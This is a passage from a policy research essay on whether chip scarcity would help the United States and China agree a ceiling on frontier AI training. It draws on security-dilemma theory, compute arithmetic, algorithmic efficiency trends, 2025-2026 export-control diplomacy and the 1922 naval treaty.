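| Shortage, if it also makes racing more expensive | 4 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 60 percent |

The second row shows the hunters' problem. A state loses more from being cheated when chips are scarce, so it needs more confidence in its rival before it will hold back. The third row shows the best counterargument, which also comes from Jervis. He thought the dilemma would be weaker when pressing needs at home meant that a state gave up more to arm itself. In a shortage, every chip used for frontier training could have served paying customers instead. If that lowers the value of racing by one point, the state needs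 less confidence than it did when chips were plentiful.

Which effect is larger depends on what each government fears. Leaders who think losing the race means losing their independence will worry most that rivals will cheat, while those who see AI mainly as a source of economic growth will focus more on the cost of racing.

Jervis suggested making cooperation safer through inspection and by splitting a large bargain into small steps. For example, governments could exchange lists of data centres before they suspended any training. If one side broke its promise at that stage, the other would lose little.

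He also observed that states without enough essential supplies may try to control the places those supplies come from, which partly explains Japan's drive into China and South-East Asia before the Second World War. For AI chips, that place is Taiwan. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) worry about a different danger, that China might attack Taiwan to cut off American supply. When China could buy Taiwan's best chips, a war would have cut off its own supply too, but export controls have weakened that restraint. They also think the United States is unlikely to make enough chips at home before 2030. Once it could, China would gain less from cutting off Taiwan, so Beijing could see its opportunity shrinking.

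Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter more than chips in any decision about Taiwan, and they do not predict an attack. They mention China's fragile economy, doubts about its army's readiness, and the possibility that Beijing thinks American hopes for AI are exaggerated. The motive they describe also depends on an unequal shortage. If an earthquake had already stopped Taiwan's factories, China would have no chip supply left to cut off. Jervis adds that states would not need to control foreign supplies if an international authority could guarantee access to them. An AI agreement could try to guarantee access to chips.

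The intensity of the race is also in some doubt. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that Scharre, a defence analyst, thinks military spending on AI is growing far too slowly for a true arms race and that the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. It also notes that arms races do not reliably lead to war. A security dilemma can still prevent an agreement, but reassurance and inspection are more likely to work when rivals fear each other than when one is set on winning.

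### Who gets the blame

The target of an export ban learns that its rival was willing to harm it, whereas an earthquake in Taiwan would leave both the American and Chinese governments with fewer chips but no new information about each other's intentions.

In the calculation above, an earthquake changes only the values, while a ban also lowers p, the target's estimate of the chance that its rival will keep an agreement. Suppose a state's estimate starts at 70 percent and the values are those in the third row, where it needs 60 percent to keep to the limit. It would keep to the limit after an earthquake, but not after a ban that reduced its estimate to 50 percent, even if both left it with the same number of chips.

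China's reaction to an American rule of November 2026 is consistent with this. The rule restricts Chinese companies' use of powerful data centres abroad, which supply roughly 30 percent of those companies' AI compute, according to Kok and colleagues. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two governments (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from a consensus between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). These accusations of broken understandings matter more for a treaty than complaints about harm.

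But official protests are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures only if the United States persisted, and asked for consultation in the same statement.

Unlike an earthquake, a ban also gives negotiators something to bargain with, because the government that imposed it can lift it. Washington could offer to relax its controls if China accepted a training limit. Jervis was wary of such pressure. He argued that the target can refuse to cooperate unless deadlock is its worst outcome, and that over time it is likely to conclude that the state applying the pressure is aggressive.

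If China blockaded Taiwan, the United States would blame China for the resulting chip shortage. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would probably reject the charge. An agreement would then have to deal with both chips and Taiwan, so a blockade would be a much worse starting point for negotiations than an earthquake.

Even a shortage caused by a natural disaster could lead to blame, depending on how governments shared the remaining supply. After an earthquake in Taiwan, chip factories in Arizona would still be working. If Washington followed CNAS's reasoning and kept their output for the United States and its allies, Beijing might soon blame the United States for much of China's shortage. Governments that wanted to keep talks possible would need an early agreement on how to allocate the remaining chips.

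### Competition as a reason for a ceiling

Competition can also give both rivals a reason to stop. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain and Russia both built railways there, their advantages might cancel out, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money" for nothing. The memorandum still favoured building, since the worst outcome was for Russia alone to have a railway. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build one.

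A ceiling on training is equivalent to neither side building. In a shortage, rivals bid up the price of a limited supply of chips and may end up with about the same shares as before. If both agreed to hold back, they could save much of the money they spend on chips.

A ceiling would also make extra chips less valuable. Suppose the largest permitted run needs half a unit of compute. A leader with 10 units and a follower with 1 could both do it, and another half unit would not let either legally do a larger one. Extra chips would still be useful for serving customers, and for a run above the ceiling if one side decided to cheat. The ceiling would therefore ease the competition only while each side believed the other was complying.

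Chips may be zero-sum in a shortage, but both rivals face the dangers of frontier AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. This argument matters most for persuading the leader, the country with more compute. The follower already has a reason to want a ceiling, because it would stop the leader from using its larger stock of chips for larger training runs. A leader with ten times as much compute may expect to win, and saving money is then a poor reason to stop. It would need to believe that even winning the race could put it in serious danger.

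## Whether a chip shortage would itself cap frontier training

The argument that scarcity makes limits easier to accept assumes that a shortage reduces the largest training run a state could carry out. If it does not, a state gives up as much by signing a limit during a shortage as at any other time. The size of that run depends more on how many chips the state already has than on how many new ones it can get. A shortage slows the supply of new chips, but those already in data centres keep working.

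### What a shortage does to the installed base

The installed base changes each year by simple bookkeeping:

next year's base = this year's base + deliveries − chips that fail

The middle of the range estimated above for mid-2026 is 40 million H100-equivalents. If that base grows to 2.5 times its size in a year, it reaches 100 million, a net addition of 60 million after chip failures. A shortage that halved this addition would still leave 70 million, 75% more than before.

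If chip supply stopped and 5 percent of chips failed each year, about 31 million H100-equivalents would remain after five years. At a 15 percent annual failure rate, about 18 million would remain, close to the total that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

### How many chips a run needs

Many developers train in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, half its 8-bit rating. Suppose it achieves 40 percent of that speed and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then

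10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP per chip

The number of chips a run needs is its size divided by this figure. These assumptions are more conservative than the 8-bit ones used earlier and raise every chip count by a factor of about 2.5.

| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | Share of a base of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 300 | 0.0007 percent |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 0.007 percent |
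| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 0.07 percent |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 0.7 percent |
| 10^28 FLOP | 2.9 million | 7 percent |
| 10^29 FLOP | 29 million | 73 percent |

One percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and the same share of the mid-2026 total could perform twice that.

The published proposals set ceilings between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, all far below what existing chips allow. If the United States holds 72 percent of existing compute and China 10 percent, in line with deliveries since 2022, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 1 percent of American compute and 7 percent of Chinese compute. The earlier example, in which a shortage limits a state to 10^27 FLOP, therefore fits neither of the two countries whose agreement matters most. It might fit a smaller country with a few hundred thousand chips.

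A supply stop would still cap training eventually, somewhere between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP. A run of 10^28 FLOP would need 2.9 million H100-equivalents working together, or about fourteen data centres of the average size in Epoch AI's July count of very large sites. Countries would give up little by accepting a treaty ceiling at that level during a supply stop, but nobody has proposed one.

These figures treat a country's chips as a single pool, but many companies own them and use them for different things. A shortage would constrain a single company much sooner. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Late-November rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips imply a price of roughly $5 per H100-equivalent hour. At that price, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $3.5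 billion, about a third of Anthropic's quarterly spending. A company would think hard before committing that much, and a shortage that raised rents further might well stop it. A government that pooled several companies' chips could carry out such a run much more easily.

### What the chips are doing now

How much compute a developer could add to its largest training run depends on which other uses it would have to take chips from. Developers use compute for final training runs, the experiments that precede them, and serving customers. Few public figures show how they divide it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, lists compute allocation among the things developers should report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives figures from it, but only for the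 research side. In one week of July, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute, and research led by AI systems used about 12 percent.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a fuller disclosure every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check. Their sample disclosure, which uses made-up percentages to show the format, gives 64 percent of compute to research that makes models more capable and 19 percent to customers, with the rest going to safeguards, other research and idle chips.

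Anthropic's own statements allow a rough estimate for final training runs. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to a clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. At $5 an hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $350 million, or 3.5 percent of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter. Three such models in a quarter would take about a tenth of that spending. The largest models probably cost more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that its next big run will take about 1.5 × 10^27.

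A developer can protect its final training runs from a chip shortage if they use a small share of its compute. For example, a developer might plan to use 4 percent of its total compute over the period of a run on its largest run. If a shortage halves that total, the developer can keep the run at its planned size by raising its share to 8 percent, which leaves 92 percent of the reduced total for other uses instead of 96. If the run already needed a third of the planned total, the same shortage would raise its share to two-thirds, and most developers could not spare that much.

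Developers can also take chips from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the top laboratories, for purposes such as image generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems. It estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled in a year, so a developer growing fourfold increases its share of the total by a third. If the supply of new chips stopped, the leading developers could keep growing for some time by outbidding everyone else.

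### Customers want the same chips

One could argue instead that companies will use their chips to serve customers before they train new models. Serving a model keeps using compute after training ends, for as long as people ask it questions, and a better model attracts more use. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, May 2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers had already complained about rate limits and blocked third-party tools, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

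New chips relieve some of this pressure. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Chips have improved more at serving models than in raw speed, so each new one can serve more customers. But this improvement would end if the supply of new chips stopped.

Customer demand probably limits the largest training runs in a long shortage, though less than it first appears. A developer that stops training to serve current users risks losing them to a rival with a better model, so it has stronger reasons to cut experiments, free accounts or less profitable products than its largest runs. Training and serving also overlap. Dean and Larsen's categories allow for customer conversations that later become training data, and reinforcement learning has a model generate many answers, which is the same kind of work as serving.

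Governments care less than companies do about lost sales. A state that believed it was in a race could order chips moved from recommender systems to a training cluster, as states have taken over factories in wartime. Customer demand therefore restrains companies in peacetime but does little to restrain governments that fear each other, and governments are the parties a treaty has to bind.

### Why fewer FLOP are enough each year

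A model's capability also depends on more than chips. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that outside estimates of the compute behind Claude have usually been too high. But he thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives some of his evidence. Developers measure pretraining, the first stage of training, by its loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. These comparisons show that the size of pretraining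 is a poor guide to capability, but reinforcement learning also uses compute, so they don't show that developers can improve capability without compute.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C FLOP today, the ceiling is L and efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then

years until the capability fits under the ceiling = log(C/L) ÷ log(g)

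The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Its lowest rate is the bottom of the range that Barnett cites. The highest is a rumour about AI companies' internal progress, mentioned by Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until it fits under 10^25 FLOP | Years until it fits under 10^24 FLOP |
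|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The table omits a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP because it would already permit the capability. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would have been legal under the two loosest proposals. Those ceilings are easy to agree to, mainly because they forbid so little of what developers do now. The two strictest would have forbidden any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but with sixfold gains, even the ceiling of 10^24 would allow an equally capable model in under three years.

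To hold capability steady at that rate, a ceiling of 10^26 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and to 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets the parties change the thresholds after it takes effect. But each reduction would reopen negotiations, and governments would have to give up training runs that had been legal the year before.

Domestic regulation has already faced a similar problem. Anthropic treated 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it backed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese article on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reports that the company has recommended 10^25 instead since June 2026. McCandlish said the higher threshold could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the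 rules. He also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. These thresholds determine which developers are regulated rather than limiting training, but they too become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about fifteen months of progress.

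backslashN sees bad news here for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Plan A would let everyone publish their algorithms on the theory that only monitored clusters are big enough to exploit them, and each gain in efficiency lowers the size that is big enough. Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. By his guess, methods that became available in 2026 improve efficiency about threefold, which would bring the cost of a model like Fable 5.0 down from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP. That is still 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which is a large installation.

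### Whether better algorithms need more chips

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on chips. If those experiments need a growing supply of chips, a shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as hardware growth, and would restrain AI more than one would estimate from chip counts alone. If small experiments are enough, a shortage would hardly slow algorithmic progress.

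There is good evidence that many AI innovations are first developed with little computing power. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that developers found about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less than eight H100 chips' worth of capacity. A determined laboratory could still get eight chips in any plausible shortage.

Practitioners told interviewers that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, as Scher also notes, so a developer has to test promising ideas at larger scale. Some of the most important innovations also help more as runs grow. Davidson's example is "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each input. In his invented numbers, it makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A laboratory whose runs had stopped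 growing would gain less from designs like this.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress at a small scale by training models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year, far short of sixfold a year. One would expect such a gap if algorithms helped more in large runs. But Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and companies' private methods, and they used fairly easy tests, so scale may explain only part of the gap.

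Davidson thinks training efficiency would improve more slowly without growth in compute, but not drastically. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, an apparent efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. To measure what the gain would be without extra chips, he suggests training a model with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, a gain of 2.5 times. These numbers are invented, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

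METR, a research group that evaluates AI developers, credited AI systems with 80 percent of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more chips to test their ideas, and that AI's share falls below half after accounting for those chips. Tadepalli concludes that rules restricting research compute would be more effective than METR's estimate implies. However, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

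One of the models Tadepalli uses, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes it possible to estimate what a shortage would do:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute fell by half and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to 0.5^0.45, or about 73 percent of its former rate. A sixfold yearly efficiency gain would fall to about 3.7-fold. A capability that initially needed ten times the compute allowed by a ceiling would fit under it after about 1.8 years instead of 1.3. But if AI systems doubled the effective supply of research labour in the meantime, progress would be about 7 percent faster than before the shortage.

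A halving is also a harsh assumption. If chip supply stopped, research compute would stop growing, but it would not shrink unless developers moved chips to serving customers or to larger training runs. In Greenblatt's model, fourfold annual growth in research compute makes progress 1.9 times faster each year, even with no additional labour. A supply stop would end that acceleration, but algorithms would keep improving at about the rate they had reached when the factories stopped.

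Evidence from 2026 fits this picture, although it covers only a tight market. Chip production was the main constraint on AI companies for much of the year, yet METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell four to ten times faster than it had between 2022 and 2025, as Radar Digital reports. Measured capability gains did not speed up to match, for reasons researchers dispute, but they did not slow down either. In November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, above the earlier trend, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so its researchers were not working with a fixed stock of chips, and nobody has yet observed frontier research under a chip supply that has stopped growing.

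## What the United States and China did about chips and AI limits in 2025 and 2026

American and Chinese officials have been negotiating in a tight chip market since late 2025 but have not agreed on any limit on AI training. They made one deal over scarce goods, and Washington wrote the chip shortage into an export rule. This period partially tests both positions. If scarcity makes limits easier to agree, the two governments might have traded restraint for supply, or at least discussed a ceiling on training. If it makes rivals compete harder, each should have guarded its chips more closely as supply tightened. American chip policy, however, followed trade talks and a smuggling scandal more closely than it followed the chip market.

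### The truce of October 2025

On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department published the "Affiliates Rule", which extended export restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Nine days later China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

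Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to suspend some export controls for a year. China suspended its new rare-earth controls. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

The truce is the best evidence from these two years that dependence on scarce goods can produce a deal. Each government could hurt the other's industries by withholding something, and each dropped a measure to get the other to stop. Compliance was also fairly easy to check, because companies would soon notice if their rare earths didn't arrive.

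A training limit would be harder to trade in this way. The two governments had created the threatened shortages with rules only weeks old, and could end them by suspending those rules. Neither could end the shortage at TSMC by suspending a rule. The truce also required each side only to stop restricting the other, whereas a training limit would require each to restrict its own companies. The truce left in place the American ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips.

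The threats continued. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of retaliation against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains", according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). The truce may have held mainly because each side could still hurt the other.

### Washington offers chips and Beijing declines them

American policy on chips for China had already reversed twice before the truce, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department said it would license the H20. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

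In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Under the January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials would judge licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule required certification that exports would not delay American orders, and it capped shipments of each chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory also had to test the chips before export. A separate tariff gave the US government a quarter of the proceeds, so it had a financial reason to allow the sales.

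CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated that the cap would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s. It also argued that exporters could not credibly make the certification about American orders, because H200s compete with Nvidia's newer chips for memory and for TSMC's production lines and packaging. CNAS noted that the rule protected only American buyers, so exports to China could still delay orders from American allies.

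The United States licensed about ten Chinese companies anyway, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The total could reach 750,000 chips. Nvidia could have supplied most of them from the roughly 700,000 it had unsold in late 2025. By mid-2026, China had received roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, about 10 percent of the world's AI compute. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the licensed chips could have increased China's compute by nearly a fifth.

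The United States offered China, its main rival, a large amount of compute while American companies were waiting for chips. This fits poorly with the claim that scarcity makes a leading country hoard compute. The shortage did affect the wording of the rule, though, and the offer covered only an older chip that American buyers had largely stopped ordering.

Beijing turned down most of the H200s on offer. According to CNAS, Chinese customs authorities told agents in January that the chips could not enter the country, while other officials told companies to buy them only if necessary and discussed exemptions for universities. Brookings found that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May. In July an American trade official said that very few had been sold to China and Hong Kong combined. Bessent still described a "paucity of orders" in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,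 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Brookings attributes the refusal largely to Beijing's wish for its own chip industry and compares it to China's treatment of foreign payment cards. Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while a local network, UnionPay, developed. Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction until 2024, and Visa is still waiting for a licence.

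Brookings also thinks Chinese authorities care more about spreading good-enough AI through the economy than about having the best model. If so, China would give up less by accepting limits on frontier training than Americans tend to assume.

Brookings also argues that after Washington banned the H20 chip and then allowed it again within about three months, Beijing concluded that it could not rely on access to American chips. Chinese negotiators would presumably be just as wary if Washington promised chips in return for a training limit.

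Chinese companies still wanted the chips. Brookings calls their reported use of American chips in overseas data centres marginal, but Kok and colleagues estimate that such centres supply about 30 percent of the companies' AI compute, which suggests that the use is substantial.

### The May summit and the September calls for a slowdown

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Stan reports that at the May summit in Beijing they discussed working together on AI safety standards but signed nothing. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that they had not discussed chip export controls. According to Brookings, he said only that the controls were not a major topic. On either account, nobody seems to have seriously tried to trade access to chips for limits on AI.

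In early September, Bessent said publicly, in the remark quoted earlier, that a pause was impossible because China would not pause. The same week, at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

In the stag-hunt calculation above, Bessent's view amounts to setting p, the chance that the rival keeps to the limit, at zero. A state that believes this should race under all three sets of values in the table, even if scarce chips make racing more expensive. A shortage could help only by making Chinese compliance more believable, for instance if China plainly lacked the chips for a secret training run.

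On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Trump rejected the idea within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

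Bessent also said that AI companies could "stop any time", according to KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). But if one company stops alone, its competitors may carry on, which is the same problem Bessent saw for the United States.

China's foreign ministry did not welcome the executives' proposal either. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

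Guo said more the next day, when a reporter asked how China assessed the risks. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control". He pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and named the United Nations as the main channel for global rules.

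Other Chinese statements also concern who sets the rules. In a keynote speech in Shanghai in July, Xi called for a "just and equitable system" of global AI governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said more bluntly that the "control" the United States proposed would make China accept an order partly defined by American companies, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*.

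None of these statements shows that China would refuse a limit that the United States also accepted. Bessent made a prediction that his own government did not test, because it had rejected a slowdown. The Chinese statements are also not evidence that Beijing would agree. Guo endorsed safeguards, which could mean only testing and technical standards, and did not mention a ceiling on training.

Before meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). Xi and Trump then held a summit in Washington on 24 September. In early October, Bessent said the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

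By November, Bessent was describing an established dialogue in which the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Testing and incident reporting would be worth discussing regardless of chip supply, especially after the July hacking incidents.

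### The November rule and the Shenzhen summit

The 16 November rule, which China protested, dealt with chips that Chinese companies rent rather than buy. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sellers need additional licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion.

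Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated aim of making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. In effect, the United States was trying to limit China's training without accepting any limit on its own.

The immediate cause seems to have been a scandal. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed.

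*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who implied that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not written the rule. Pressure had also been building in Congress, where the House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Neither the rule nor the pressure in Congress required a chip shortage.

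Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, concern for the relationship restrained American chip policy for at least part of the shortage.

The rule took effect on the day Trump left for Asia, and Xi still met him in Shenzhen three days later. When Bessent returned, he announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He sometimes described the scope as "any military decisions" and sometimes as only "major" operations. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

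This was the two leaders' main agreement on AI in 2026. It limits how armed forces use AI but not how developers train it, and Bessent did not mention a ceiling on training, a pause or inspections. He said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The tariff truce was still unsettled and seemed likely to depend on another meeting in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne.

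The military understanding is weak evidence that scarcity helps diplomacy. Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, at a time when electric power constrained AI companies more often than chips did. But the Shenzhen meeting shows that Washington could tighten its chip controls without ending talks on AI, even in the same week.

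### Whether policy followed the chip market

If scarcity made American policy stricter, controls should have tightened as chips became harder to get. The table lists the main decisions alongside the state of the market. It includes guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026).

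| Date | Chip market | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TSMC's 3-nanometre lines had recently run at about 70 percent of capacity | Blocks the H20 |
| July 2025 | Power still the more common constraint | Allows the H20 again |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Demand about three times what TSMC could make | Allows the H200, with conditions |
| May 2026 | Chip production the main constraint | Confirms the licence requirement for subsidiaries abroad |
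| November 2026 | Still short, with some signs of easing | Restricts overseas data centres |

Washington's largest concession came when the shortage was already severe, and its broadest new restriction came as some rental prices were falling. Five decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and officials may take months to write a rule. But trade negotiations, revenue and the Megaspeed affair explain the timing better than chip supply does.

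The period is also a poor test of whether scarcity makes limits easier to agree, because both countries still had enough chips to exceed the proposed ceilings. Their governments would therefore have given up nearly as much by signing a limit as they would have with plentiful chips. Their failure to agree on one is weak evidence of what they would do if factories stopped making chips altogether.

The shortage was also much worse for China. American companies had to wait for the newest chips, while Chinese companies could not legally buy them. China could therefore blame the United States for much of its shortage, and a dispute over export controls would have strained relations even if TSMC had had spare capacity.

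The January rule is the most direct evidence of how scarcity affected policy, because American officials included competition for factory capacity in its conditions for selling chips to China. This modestly supports the view that shortage hardens policy, although the rule concerned exports rather than AI training and accompanied a relaxation of export controls. In the September argument over a slowdown, Trump and Bessent talked about winning, and Guo talked about who should make the rules. None of them cited the chip shortage as a reason for or against a limit.

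## Arms treaties that wrote down limits states already faced, from 1922 onward

No rival states have signed a limit on AI training, so the best evidence on whether scarcity helps them agree comes from arms treaties. In 1922 the five largest navies agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, when most of their governments were short of money. Historians and strategists still argue about whether the treaty prevented any construction or only ruled out ships the signatories could no longer afford.

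In 1922 the naval powers were short of money but had plenty of steel and shipyards, so the naval case is evidence of whether rivals will agree to limits when racing becomes too expensive. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if chip supply stopped and no amount of money could buy more.

### Three building programmes and their cost

In 1916 Congress authorised a navy as strong as any in the world. By 1921 the United States had seven battleships and six battle cruisers under construction, according to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, eds., 1994). Japan was pursuing an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, none more than eight years old. Its naval budget grew nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, as Costlow (2022) reports in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*. Britain had work under way on four very large ships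 to keep up.

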